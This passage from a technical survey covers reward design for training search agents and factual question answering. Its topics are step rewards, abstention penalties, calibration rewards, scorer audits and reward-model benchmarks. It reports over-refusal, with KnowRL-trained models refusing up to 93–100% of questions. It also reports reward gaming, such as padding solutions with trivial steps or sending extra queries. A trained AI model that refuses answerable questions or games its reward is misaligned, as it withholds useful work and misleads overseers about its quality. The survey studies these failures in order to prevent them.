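With β, the weight on step rewards, set to 0, average exact match over five question sets was 38.3%. It peaked at 40.7% with β at 0.3 and fell to 38.4% at 0.9. This is the cleanest comparison of step rewards with an answer-only reward among these experiments, because only β changed. The paper also reports a much larger lead over a "GRPO baseline" that scored 33.6%, but that baseline skipped the fine-tuning on highly rated steps. A simple explanation for the decline at high β is that the scorer makes mistakes, and a larger weight makes the policy learn more of them.

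### Rules against wasted searches

Some faults in a search are easy to detect without judging its logic. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LeTS*, used the overlap between sets of retrieved passages:

overlap = number of passages in both sets / number of passages in either set

In a trajectory with the right answer, LeTS scores each search step as 1 minus the largest overlap between its passages and those of any earlier step. If an agent's first two searches each return three passages and two passages appear in both, the overlap is 2/4 (two shared passages out of four distinct ones) and the second search scores 0.5. In a trajectory with a wrong answer, LeTS compares each step's passages with those found by a successful attempt at the same question. A step that found the same passages scores highly, even though its trajectory failed.

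LeTS then uses these scores to adjust the ordinary GRPO advantage without changing its sign. Suppose the adjustment is 20% for a step that scores one standard deviation above or below its trajectory's average. In a failed trajectory with an advantage of −1, a search that far above the average gets −0.8 and one that far below it gets −1.2. In a successful trajectory with an advantage of +1, they get +1.2 and +0.8.

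The researchers compared LeTS with ReSearch, an agent trained only on final answers. With the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average exact match on four multi-hop sets rose from 38.95% with ReSearch to 41.56% with LeTS. Most of that gain came from Bamboogle, where accuracy rose by 8.8 points, or 11 of only 125 questions. The average gain on the other three sets was about half a point. The effect on efficiency was larger, with LeTS making 30.85% fewer searches and generating 11.15% fewer tokens, according to the paper.

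Overlap only detects repeated passages. It doesn't detect a search for something the policy already knew, or a false statement from memory that a search would have corrected. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, test for both. They require the policy to divide its reasoning into marked steps, each with or without a search:

- For a step with a search, the policy answers the query again without searching. If GPT-4.1 mini finds that this answer is equivalent to the step's conclusion, the search was unnecessary.
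- For a step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks the reasoning and the conclusion. If they are wrong, the policy should have searched.

The test for unnecessary searches is clever but strict, because it penalises an agent for looking up a fact to confirm it. Doing so is often sensible, since an agent can't always tell a reliable memory from a false one. The test also depends on the step's conclusion being right. If an agent believes Curie was born in Kraków and misreads the passage as confirming this, the two answers match and the test wrongly marks the search as unnecessary. The test for missing searches relies on GPT-5 mini's memory, so it can miss errors that the two models share, unless the checker also searches.

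HiPRAG's step reward raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on seven question sets from 61.2% to 67.2%, compared with the same GRPO training without that reward. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer, which is more lenient than exact match. Unnecessary searches fell from 5.2% to 2.3% of all searches. The starting figure of 27% in the paper's abstract comes from earlier agents trained in other ways. Among steps without a search, the share containing something false fell from 43.3% to 32.6%.

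Most of the gain came from catching false statements made without a search. On a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 59.3% without the step reward. Penalising only missing searches raised it to 63.3%, and penalising unnecessary searches as well raised it to 64.1%. Penalising only unnecessary searches lowered it to 58.8%, because the policy searched less often and made more mistakes from memory.

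HiPRAG did much worse in the ProRAG experiments. There it averaged 32.6% exact match over five question sets, compared with 38.5% for Search-R1. Exact match penalises a long answer that contains the right name, and this may account for some of the gap, but the two papers still disagree about which agent is better. (The ProRAG results need care as well. All its baselines supposedly use the newer Qwen3-8B, but its figures for ReasonRAG are the same as those published for Qwen2.5-7B.)

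### Should a failed answer earn credit for good steps?

HiPRAG's step reward applies only if the final answer is right. Its formula is

reward = A(1 − λ_f) + λ_f F + λ_p · A · F · (good steps / all steps)

A is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 if the trajectory follows the required format. Wu and colleagues set λ_f to 0.2 and λ_p to 0.4. A well-formatted trajectory with the right answer and three good steps out of four gets 1.3. A well-formatted trajectory with a wrong answer gets 0.2, however well the agent searched.

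The condition stops a policy from earning reward for good steps that don't lead to a right answer, but the policy can still gain by padding. A right answer with one good step and one bad one gets 1.2, and adding eight trivially true steps would raise the reward to 1.36. The researchers warn that when the bonus is too large, the policy instead favours short, cautious plans and stops adding steps that might correct an error.

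*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MultiSearch, an agent whose reward has a similar condition. At each step the agent sends three queries at once, then writes notes that merge the useful results. It earns a reward of 0.1 if it averages more than two queries per step and another 0.1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in its notes.

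Without a condition, an agent could easily exploit either reward, for example by sending three random queries or filling its notes with the names of every large river in Europe. MultiSearch therefore gives these rewards only when the final answer scores above 0 for word overlap with the reference. This condition is weaker than requiring a correct answer. If the reference is "Vistula River" and the agent answers "Oder River", one of the two words matches, so the agent scores 0.5 for the answer and can receive both extra rewards.

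The researchers removed parts of the method one after another, using a 3-billion-parameter model. The figures are average exact match over seven question sets:

| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.6% |
| Without the reward for notes | 40.4% |
| Also without the reward for several queries | 39.7% |
| Also without writing notes | 38.6% |
| One query per step, answer reward only | 37.4% |

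The two process rewards together added 1.9 points, and changes to how the agent searches added another 2.3. Process rewards can therefore help when they depend on the answer, but these results don't show whether the dependence itself helps, because every version with process rewards included it. The main experiments on HiPRAG don't test this either, since they vary the size of the bonus but don't give it for wrong answers.

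The five ways of scoring steps during training or data collection, together with MultiSearch's, treat failure very differently:

| Method | Basis of the step score | Credit for steps in a failed trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | Trained scorer and text match | Up to 0.07, compared with 1 for a right answer |
| ReasonRAG | Success of other completions | Yes, if other completions of the same step succeed |
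| ProRAG | Scorer trained on GPT-4o's choices | Yes, with a weight of 0.3 |
| LeTS | Overlap between passages | A smaller penalty, if another attempt succeeded |
| HiPRAG | Two judges | None |
| MultiSearch | Query count and text match | None if the answer shares no word with the reference |

A strict condition does the most harm on hard questions. With five attempts per question, a policy that is right 60% of the time will fail all five on about 1% of questions. If it is right 20% of the time, as these agents are on the difficult multi-hop set MuSiQue, it will fail all five on 33%. Under HiPRAG's reward, well-formatted attempts at such a question all get 0.2, so they give GRPO no training signal, even though some may have found every document they needed and made a mistake only in the last sentence. LeTS doesn't help either, because it has no successful attempt to compare them with.

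When every attempt fails, rewarding good steps would restore a training signal, but the step scorer alone would determine what the policy learns, and GRPO would reinforce the scorer's mistakes at full strength. This probably explains why K2V's reasoning checklist reduced accuracy when it also counted for wrong answers. Although that result comes from outside search, it is the best direct evidence for rewarding steps only when the final answer is correct.

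ProRAG, however, improved without any condition, probably in part because it normalises the step scores separately and then multiplies them by 0.3. In a group where every answer is wrong and equally well formatted, typical advantages are therefore around ±0.3, instead of the ±1 they would be if it added the rewards first and normalised the total.

MultiSearch gives some support to this explanation. It also normalises each reward separately, and when the researchers switched to ordinary GRPO, which adds the rewards together before normalising, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 38.4%. The policy quickly learned to send several queries, which earned the easiest of the three rewards, and improved more slowly at answering. How MultiSearch combined its rewards thus mattered more than the process rewards.

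Making step rewards conditional on the final answer seems safer when the step score is easy to exploit, such as a count of queries. When a policy fails most questions and people have checked the step scorer, a small, separately normalised reward for good steps is probably worth the risk. The missing experiment would train the same search agent using the same step scores, with and without the condition, and compare the results on easy and hard questions.

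### Long research reports

All these agents give short answers that a program can compare with a reference. Many people use search agents for longer work, such as a report on a medical treatment or a company's history. Two good reports on the same subject may share hardly any sentences, so a developer can't base either the final reward or the process rewards on matching a reference.

A rubric reward replaces the reference answer with a list of criteria for the particular question. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is a weighted share:

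reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Zhou and colleagues cite *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, as part of a growing body of work on training policies this way. They say the argument behind this work is that a policy learns a complex goal better from separate criteria than from one overall score. They regard VERITAS as a coarse three-item rubric and suggest that developers could next generate a rubric automatically for each question.

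Suppose the task is to explain why Marie Curie left Warsaw to study in Paris. A hypothetical rubric gives 3 points for saying that the University of Warsaw did not admit women, 2 for her agreement with her sister to support each other's studies, 1 for the secret classes she attended in Warsaw, and 2 for citing a source for every date. A report that gives the main reason and cites its dates scores 5 out of 8. A report that omits the main reason but meets the other three criteria also scores 5. Different weights would change this result, but a developer who considers one criterion essential has to make the rest of the reward depend on it.

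A language model that writes a grading rubric from memory can put its own factual errors into it, so it should search first. Even an accurate rubric can't cover every good point, so a report gets no credit for an important discovery that the rubric's writer did not expect.

A fixed rubric becomes less useful during training. Once every report in a group mentions Curie's sister, that criterion adds the same amount to every score, which GRPO then subtracts. The remaining differences may come from criteria that the judge marks inconsistently. A developer can replace such criteria with new ones based on the policy's current reports, including penalties for any tricks it has learned. Rewards from different stages of training are then not comparable, so a rising score doesn't by itself prove that the reports are getting better.

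Citation checks test a narrower quality, namely whether the cited pages support the report. They need two measures:

citation precision = claims supported by their citations / claims with citations

citation coverage = claims supported by their citations / all claims that need a source

If a report makes ten factual claims and cites sources for six, and those sources support five of the six, its precision is 5/6, or 0.83, and its coverage is 5/10, or 0.50. Both measures are necessary because an agent rewarded only for precision could cite a source for its safest claim and leave the other nine without one, giving a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.10.

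These checks take less work than checking claims on the open web, because the trajectory already contains the passages the agent read and no new search is needed. A program can confirm that each cited page appeared in the search results, which catches invented sources, and an entailment model can then check whether the passage supports the claim. But these checks measure only faithfulness to the passages, so, as with GopherCite's quotations, they can't detect unreliable pages or missing evidence.

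To detect missing evidence, a scorer would have to examine what the agent found but did not cite, or search for opposing sources itself. VERITAS does part of this by flagging thoughts that ignore or contradict a passage. But it also used an exact-match reward to keep the model tied to right answers, and a long report has no fixed answer to match. The rubric, the citation check and the step score may all come from language models, so if a policy learns to satisfy all of them, there is no fixed answer to check it against.

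## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

A search agent may find nothing useful, and a model answering from memory may never have learned the fact. In either case, the best response is often to abstain. Whether a policy learns to do this depends on how much reward it gets for abstaining compared with guessing.

### How a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

Suppose a right answer earns +1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. If a policy has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

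p − c(1 − p)

This is more than 0, the reward for abstaining, only when

p > c / (1 + c)

When c = 0, answering earns a positive reward on average, however small the chance of being right. When c = 1, that chance must be above 50%, and when c = 3, above 75%. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns +0.1 on average when c = 0 and −0.8 when c = 1.

The same thing happens inside a GRPO group. Suppose a policy gives four responses to the question about the river in Marie Curie's birthplace:

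| Response | Reward, c = 0 | Minus group mean | Reward, c = 1 | Minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vistula" | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
| "Oder" | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| "Seine" | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

With c = 0, training discourages the abstention as strongly as each of the two wrong answers, while with c = 1 it encourages the abstention. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the abstention's advantage from −0.25 to −0.58 in the first case and from +0.25 to +0.30 in the second. In general, an abstention gets a positive advantage when the share of right answers among the group's attempts is below c/(1 + c), the same threshold as before. Here one attempt in three is right, which is below the 50% threshold for c = 1.

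GRPO can teach a policy to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone labelling those questions. To abstain correctly on a new question, the policy also needs some internal signal that its answer is unreliable.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false answers to two stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned.

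The proof links a model's ability to write true statements to its ability to recognise them. Suppose we use the model's own probabilities to classify the statements in a test set, half of them valid and half errors. If the model is reasonably well calibrated and there are many more possible errors than valid statements, the share of errors in what it writes is at least about twice its misclassification rate. This gives an estimate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound does not apply to a model that always says "I don't know", but such a model no longer imitates the text it learned from.

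Later training could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which amounts to c = 0. A model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks end up with a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the main benchmarks need to change their scoring, because adding a few tests for hallucination won't be enough.

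*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to learned reward models, since one that favours detail and confidence will teach a policy to write detailed fabrications. Hosking and colleagues found that refusing to answer lowered raters' quality scores more than any other fault, which suggests that this risk is real. The finding also suggests an obstacle to the proposed solution, since users may not want a model that often declines to answer.

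Another objection is that benchmarks don't train models, and developers can already use a different reward in training, so the argument depends on how strongly developers respond to leaderboards. New scoring would also require agreement on the value of c, and changing c can reverse the ranking of two models. The narrower claim, that a right-or-wrong reward suppresses abstention, is easier to test.

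### Three outcomes instead of two

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested it by training the same models with two rewards. One gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including abstention. The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so c was 1. Both used GRPO. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four question sets, were:

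| Documents and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No documents, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No documents, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Retrieved documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Retrieved documents, right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Retrieved documents, TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

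The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention, as the argument predicts, but it increased wrong answers only when the model had no documents. With documents, wrong answers fell by 6.4 points because the model got much better at finding correct answers. A right-or-wrong reward therefore always encourages guessing, but it can reduce wrong answers if the model has a way to improve.

With documents, TruthRL gave 7.8 points fewer right answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong answers than the right-or-wrong reward. These differences cancel out at c = 0.27, so TruthRL is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Without documents, they cancel out at c = 0.13. For Qwen2.5-7B, the other model in the study, the values are 0.29 with documents and 0.17 without.

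These comparisons are more informative than the paper's main measure, a "truthfulness" score equal to the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. That score is the average of TruthRL's own training reward, so training should raise it. On CRAG, one of the four question sets, TruthRL raised the score with documents from 5.3% to 37.2%, but the right-or-wrong reward also raised it, to 20.8%.

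Wei and colleagues also tried teaching abstention by supervised fine-tuning. They sampled 256 responses to each training question, relabelled the question "I don't know" if none was right, and trained the model to imitate the labels. Without documents, the resulting Llama model was right 19.9% of the time and wrong 33.5%, worse than TruthRL on both counts. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) describes an older method, which automatically builds preference pairs that favour refusal on questions the model can't answer, trains a reward model on them and then uses PPO. In the same comparison, this method was right 24.9% of the time and wrong 34.7%. TruthRL's fixed rule with three outcomes did better than this learned reward model and is also simpler.

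### What other rewards imply

Other methods use different numbers, but it's easy to compare them. If a right answer earns R, abstaining earns A and a wrong answer earns W, answering pays when

p > (A − W) / (R − W)

| Reward | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues' short-answer reward (described below) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
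| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL, without its fact reward | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The last row comes from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which gives short answers a reward of 1 if they are right or openly uncertain and 0 if they are wrong. A policy could get the maximum reward by refusing every question, but Qwen3-8B did not learn to do this. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

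The paper's explanation is that the model can earn the reward with the least change by keeping its confident right answers and replacing doubtful ones with abstentions. A drift penalty like the one used for InstructGPT can produce this result. The ideal policy under such a penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the total to 1. Right answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so their ratio stays the same while wrong answers become rarer. Suppose a model starts at 60% right, 10% abstaining and 30% wrong on one question. With the wrong answers gone, it would be right 86% of the time and abstain 14%. If it starts at 5% right, 15% abstaining and 80% wrong on another, it would end at 25% right and 75% abstaining. This reward therefore needs the drift penalty, since nothing else favours a right answer over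 an abstention.

### When a policy refuses too much

*KnowRL* combines a reward for refusals with checks on the reasoning. Like FActScore, it checks each atomic fact, using Wikipedia text selected for the question. The fact reward is

fact reward = supported facts / 15, up to a maximum of 1

The 2026 version of KnowRL gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal, and −1 plus the fact reward for a wrong answer, and adds +1 or −1 for the format. Nine supported facts add 0.6, so a wrong answer with nine earns −0.4 before the format reward. Fifteen add 1, so a wrong answer earns 0. Answering then has a higher expected reward than refusing when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right, compared with 67% when the fact reward is zero. The fact reward doesn't subtract anything for unsupported facts, so a policy can also raise it by writing more.

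Fan and colleagues quote results from the KnowRL paper for Skywork-OR1, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are very hard for most models. KnowRL raised the model's refusal rate from 21.3% to 37.7% and reduced wrong answers from 76.3% to 60.3%. Right answers also fell, from 2.3% to 2.0%. For almost any use, avoiding 16 points of wrong answers is worth losing 0.3 points of right ones.

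*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), an independent reproduction, found a much more extreme case. It used 500 SimpleQA questions to test a model that KnowRL's developers had released. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, slightly more than the original paper claimed. But its refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its number of right answers fell from nine to two.

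Amatya and colleagues also repeated the training. With the paper's settings, the policy refused about 0.2% of the time throughout. When they used the learning rate in the released code, which was ten times higher, or skipped the initial supervised stage, the policy ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the time. Correcting a formatting error that had hidden some of the reasoning from the fact checker did not prevent the high refusal rates.

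A likely explanation is that GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. The supervised stage taught the model to answer and lowered its refusal rate on 300 questions from 22.7% to 3.7%. At a refusal rate of 0.2%, only about 1.6% of groups of eight responses contain a refusal, so the policy has few chances to learn that refusing is rewarded. Once refusals are common, it learns this quickly. The +1 reward for refusing is therefore a poor predictor of how often the trained model will refuse.

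Refusing can also be hard to unlearn. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that arises with fixed rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training the policy gets most questions wrong, so most groups of sampled responses encourage abstention. If the policy starts abstaining every time, all the rewards in a group are equal and GRPO provides no training signal, so the policy never learns to answer the questions it could have.

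UCPO, a method described in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), removes the early pressure to abstain by giving zero advantage to every response in a group unless the group contains both a right and a wrong answer. This also removes the most direct training signal for when to abstain, because if the policy never gets a question right, every response to that question receives zero advantage.

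Whether a high refusal rate is a failure depends on how the test scores refusals. Fan and colleagues, who developed the word-count reward CorVer, extended KnowRL training of Qwen3-4B from 100 to 200 steps. Refusals increased on all five question sets, and average accuracy fell from 20.8% to 19.1%. By the end, the model refused 26,868 of 40,964 questions, or 66%. KnowRL's rewards for right, refused and wrong answers are equivalent to c = 2, but the test counted refusals as errors, which amounts to c = 0. It therefore gave the model no credit for refusing a question it would have answered wrongly, while still lowering its score for refusing one it would have answered correctly.

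After training, the model attempted only 34% of the questions, so it got at most 34% wrong. Before training, it averaged 28.6% right answers, and if it attempted nearly every question, it got about 70% wrong. By KnowRL's standard, the trained model may well be better. But its share of right answers also fell by 9.5 points, so training did more than replace wrong answers with refusals.

### Questions that have no answer

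Some questions can't be answered. "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, because she won two. A mathematics problem may leave out a number that the solution needs. The threshold doesn't apply to such questions, since any year or number the model gives is wrong. The ideal response identifies the false premise or the missing information instead of only saying "I don't know".

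Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, included such problems in training. Their data combined trivia questions with mathematics problems, 25% of which were unanswerable by design. For short answers, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for an unreadable one. They trained on longer answers too, with a separate reward. The results for Qwen3-4B, using the version that also scored a summary of the reasoning, were:

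| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable general questions recognised | 53.9% | 96.5% |
| Unanswerable mathematics problems recognised | 5.5% | 74.2% |
| TriviaQA, right | 33.7% | 45.4% |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 65.9% | 28.9% |
| SimpleQA, right | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 70.6% | 13.0% |

The first two rows include only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The TriviaQA results are better evidence, because right answers increased while wrong ones fell by more than half. On SimpleQA the model refused or failed to answer about 85% of questions. Before training it had been right on only 3.7% of its attempts, below even the reward's 10% threshold, so refusing most of these questions was the better choice.

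Refusing was also easier to learn than answering. In the other model, MiMo-7B, wrong answers on TriviaQA fell sharply in the first 40 or so training steps, while right answers rose mainly afterwards. A developer who stops training early may therefore get a model that has learned to refuse but not yet to answer.

The trained Qwen model also refused to answer some long-form questions, including about 30% of the biography questions in a test based on FActScore. Wang and colleagues' scoring counts a long-form response with no claims as fully accurate, so these refusals account for much of the rise in fully accurate responses from 5.0% to 44.2%.

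### Rewarding stated confidence

Abstention forces a yes-or-no decision, even though a policy may be 60% sure. The alternative is to have it state its confidence and score that number as well as the answer. A scoring rule is called proper if stating one's true chance of being right gives the highest expected score. Damani and colleagues (2025) built such a reward, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

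reward = C − (q − C)²

C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which statisticians have long used to grade weather forecasts.

Suppose a policy answers "Vistula" and has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
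| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

A policy earns the most on average by stating its actual chance of being right, because the reward subtracts the squared difference between q and C. If the reward subtracted the absolute difference instead, the average would be q(2p − 1), and a policy with a 60% chance of being right would earn the most by claiming 100%.

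The first term, C, is necessary too. With the Brier score alone, a policy could get a perfect score by deliberately naming the wrong river and stating a confidence of 0%. With C included, this earns 0, while an honest answer with a chance p of being right earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR made stated confidence much more accurate than ordinary right-or-wrong training did, without reducing the accuracy of the answers. It also avoids the abstention trap, because the policy always answers and so keeps receiving feedback on which answers are right. The user or the developer can then decide which answers to withhold. At a stated confidence of 60%, an application with c = 1 would show the answer and one with c = 3 would not.

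A single confidence score works less well for a biography with thirty claims, some certain and some doubtful, because each claim needs its own confidence score and its own check. The scoring rule also depends on the reference answers being right, so a policy can learn to be confidently wrong on questions where the reference is wrong.

### Choosing the penalty

The penalty c should reflect how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. In a pub quiz, a wrong guess does no harm, so c is 0. If a wrong drug dose does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, c is 19 and the model should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. A developer who starts from the required confidence t can calculate c as t/(1 − t).

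Abstaining usually has a downside too. If c is 3 and sending each abstained question to a human expert subtracts 0.2 from the reward, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 75% to 70%. If the model can search instead, the threshold rises. Suppose a search subtracts 0.05 and leads to the right answer 90% of the time. Searching then earns 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.55 on average, so answering from memory is better only when the model's confidence is above about 89%.

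Some methods vary the reward for abstaining and leave the penalty for a wrong answer at −1. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* describes a version of TruthRL that works this way. If abstaining earns a, the threshold is (1 + a)/2, so a reward of 0.5 has the same effect as c = 3.

One value of c can't suit every user of a general-purpose model, because the same model may answer quiz questions and questions about drug doses. A developer could state the penalty in the prompt and vary it during training, so the policy learns to adjust to it. Having the model state its confidence achieves the same thing with less training, as long as that confidence is accurate for the subject.

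The formula gives the best threshold only for a policy that can judge its own chance of being right. A policy that is right only 60% of the time when it is "80% sure" will answer too often at c = 3. Setting c higher in training can compensate, but it also makes the abstention trap more likely. Starting with a small penalty and raising it once the policy gets a reasonable share of questions right should reduce that risk, though none of these experiments tested this.

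## Testing a reward before and during training

Training raises a policy's score whether or not its answers improve, so a fault in the reward can go unnoticed until people use the finished model. Developers can catch many faults earlier by testing the scorer on labelled responses before training and comparing its scores with independent measurements during training.

### Auditing a scorer

Suppose a developer takes 1,000 sentences from a policy's answers and has people check each one on the web. They find that 130 are false. The scorer flags 150 sentences as false, and 48 of those really are:

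| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 102 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 82 | 768 | 850 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

In an audit, precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the scorer flags:

precision = 48 / 150 = 32%

recall = 48 / 130 = 37%

F1 = 2 × 48 / (150 + 130) = 0.34

The scorer's overall accuracy is (48 + 768) / 1,000, or 81.6%. A scorer that never flagged anything would be 87% accurate, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when errors are rare. These numbers are invented but realistic, since TRM, the sentence scorer trained on search answers, had about the same F1 on data with a similar share of errors.

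Even this scorer could be useful in training. If each flag subtracts one point, a false sentence loses 0.37 points on average and a true one loses 0.12 (102/870), so the reward favours true sentences overall. But this assumes the scorer misses all kinds of errors about equally often. If it catches most wrong places but hardly any wrong dates, training will do little to stop the policy from inventing dates. An audit should therefore report recall separately for names, dates, quantities and causes.

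With 130 false sentences, the 95% margin of error on recall is about eight points either way, so a second scorer with a recall of 42% would not be clearly better than the first. Measuring recall separately for each of four kinds of error makes the margins wider.

An audit also goes out of date. Suppose training reduces the share of false sentences from 13% to 5%, while the scorer flags false and true sentences at the same rates as before. In 1,000 new sentences, it flags about 18 of the 50 false ones and 111 of the 950 true ones. Precision falls to 14%, so about six out of seven penalties now go to true sentences. Recall may fall too, because the remaining errors are likely to be the kinds the scorer misses. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that many reward models also become less reliable when the subject, question difficulty or reasoning format changes. Repeating the audit on fresh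 responses during training would reveal these problems.

### Trying to cheat the reward in advance

A developer can also look for ways to cheat a reward before a policy finds them. In mathematics experiments, Gao and colleagues altered correct solutions by adding nonsense steps to the end, repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the last sentence. These changes don't improve a solution, so they shouldn't raise its reward.

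Adding nonsense or repeating a middle step raised the process reward sharply, and subtracting a penalty for length did not prevent this. When the last sentence was repeated often enough, rewards with a length penalty or an adjustment for length also scored the padded solution above the original. Capping the step scores, as described earlier, reduced the problem. So did replacing each step's score with the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. Most of the scores then cancel in the total, so extra steps can't raise it without limit. These tests need only a few calls to the scorer, which takes much less compute than discovering the flaw in a training run.

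For a factual reward, the developer could edit a correct answer about Marie Curie in similar ways:

- Change her birthplace from Warsaw to Paris. The score should fall, though CorVer's might not.
- Add ten true sentences about Poland. The score should not rise.
- Delete everything except the safest claim. The score should fall if the question asked for a biography.
- Rewrite a false sentence in a more confident tone. The score should stay the same.

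Another test that takes little compute is to score the same responses with several rewards. Amatya and colleagues reproduced several factuality methods and scored each method's responses with every method's reward, adjusting for length. The results were inconsistent across rewards and with the benchmarks. The reward from a method called FAITH favoured short answers.

KnowRL's reward had a different fault. On open-ended prompts, only the part that judged the answer gave a useful signal. The policy never produced the format tags that the reward checked for, and the fact check searched for Wikipedia pages by title, which the prompts did not supply. A developer could find such a fault by plotting each part of the reward separately over a few hundred responses and looking for parts that never vary.

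### What the benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks reduce how much test data a developer has to label. Most give the reward model a better and a worse response to the same question and count how often it scores the better one higher.

*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,485 such pairs for answers based on retrieved documents. The questions came from 18 datasets, the documents from six search methods and the answers from 24 language models. Four commercial models rated the answers, and the researchers dropped prompts on which the ratings were inconsistent. This filtering removes some bad labels, but it also removes some of the hardest cases and keeps any error that all four models share. The ratings correlated with a graduate-level annotator's judgements at 0.84 overall, but only 0.74 on multi-hop questions.

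In a December 2024 test of 45 reward models, the best, Skywork-Critic-70B, chose the better answer 78.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 83.2% when some documents contained false information, 77.1% on multi-hop reasoning, 74.2% on whether to abstain and 68.1% on citations. GPT-4o averaged 69.2%. These scores are a poor guide to current models, but the low citation score is a reason to test citations separately.

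*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 response pairs. A judge should first decide whether the documents contain an answer, then compare the responses on faithfulness, then completeness and finally conciseness. Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time, and gets credit only for choosing the better response both times, so random guessing scores 25%.

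OpenAI's o1 did best overall, with 55.3%. The table compares it with SFRJudge-70B, a model trained as a judge, and MiniCheck-7B, a smaller model trained only to check whether a document supports a text:

| The better response | o1 | SFRJudge-70B | MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question that the documents can answer | 96.0% | 87.6% | 93.6% |
| Declines a question that they can't answer | 48.4% | 32.4% | 20.4% |
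| Is a more faithful answer | 84.4% | 60.8% | 83.2% |
| Is a more faithful summary | 59.2% | 54.8% | 70.4% |
| Is a more complete answer | 48.4% | 40.8% | – |
| Is a more complete summary | 63.7% | 53.4% | – |
| Is a more concise answer | 15.3% | 44.7% | – |
| Is a more concise summary | 27.0% | 36.1% | – |

All three were much better at rejecting a needless refusal than at accepting a justified one. A reward based on any of them would discourage honest abstention, so a fixed rule like TruthRL's seems safer for scoring abstentions. MiniCheck nearly matched o1 on faithful answers and beat it on faithful summaries, so a small specialised checker seems a reasonable choice for scoring faithfulness.

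o1 did worse than guessing on the part of the benchmark that tests for concise answers. The better answers there averaged 116 tokens and the wordier ones 281, so o1 seems to have preferred longer answers even when instructed to prefer shorter ones. Training on its verdicts would probably make answers longer.

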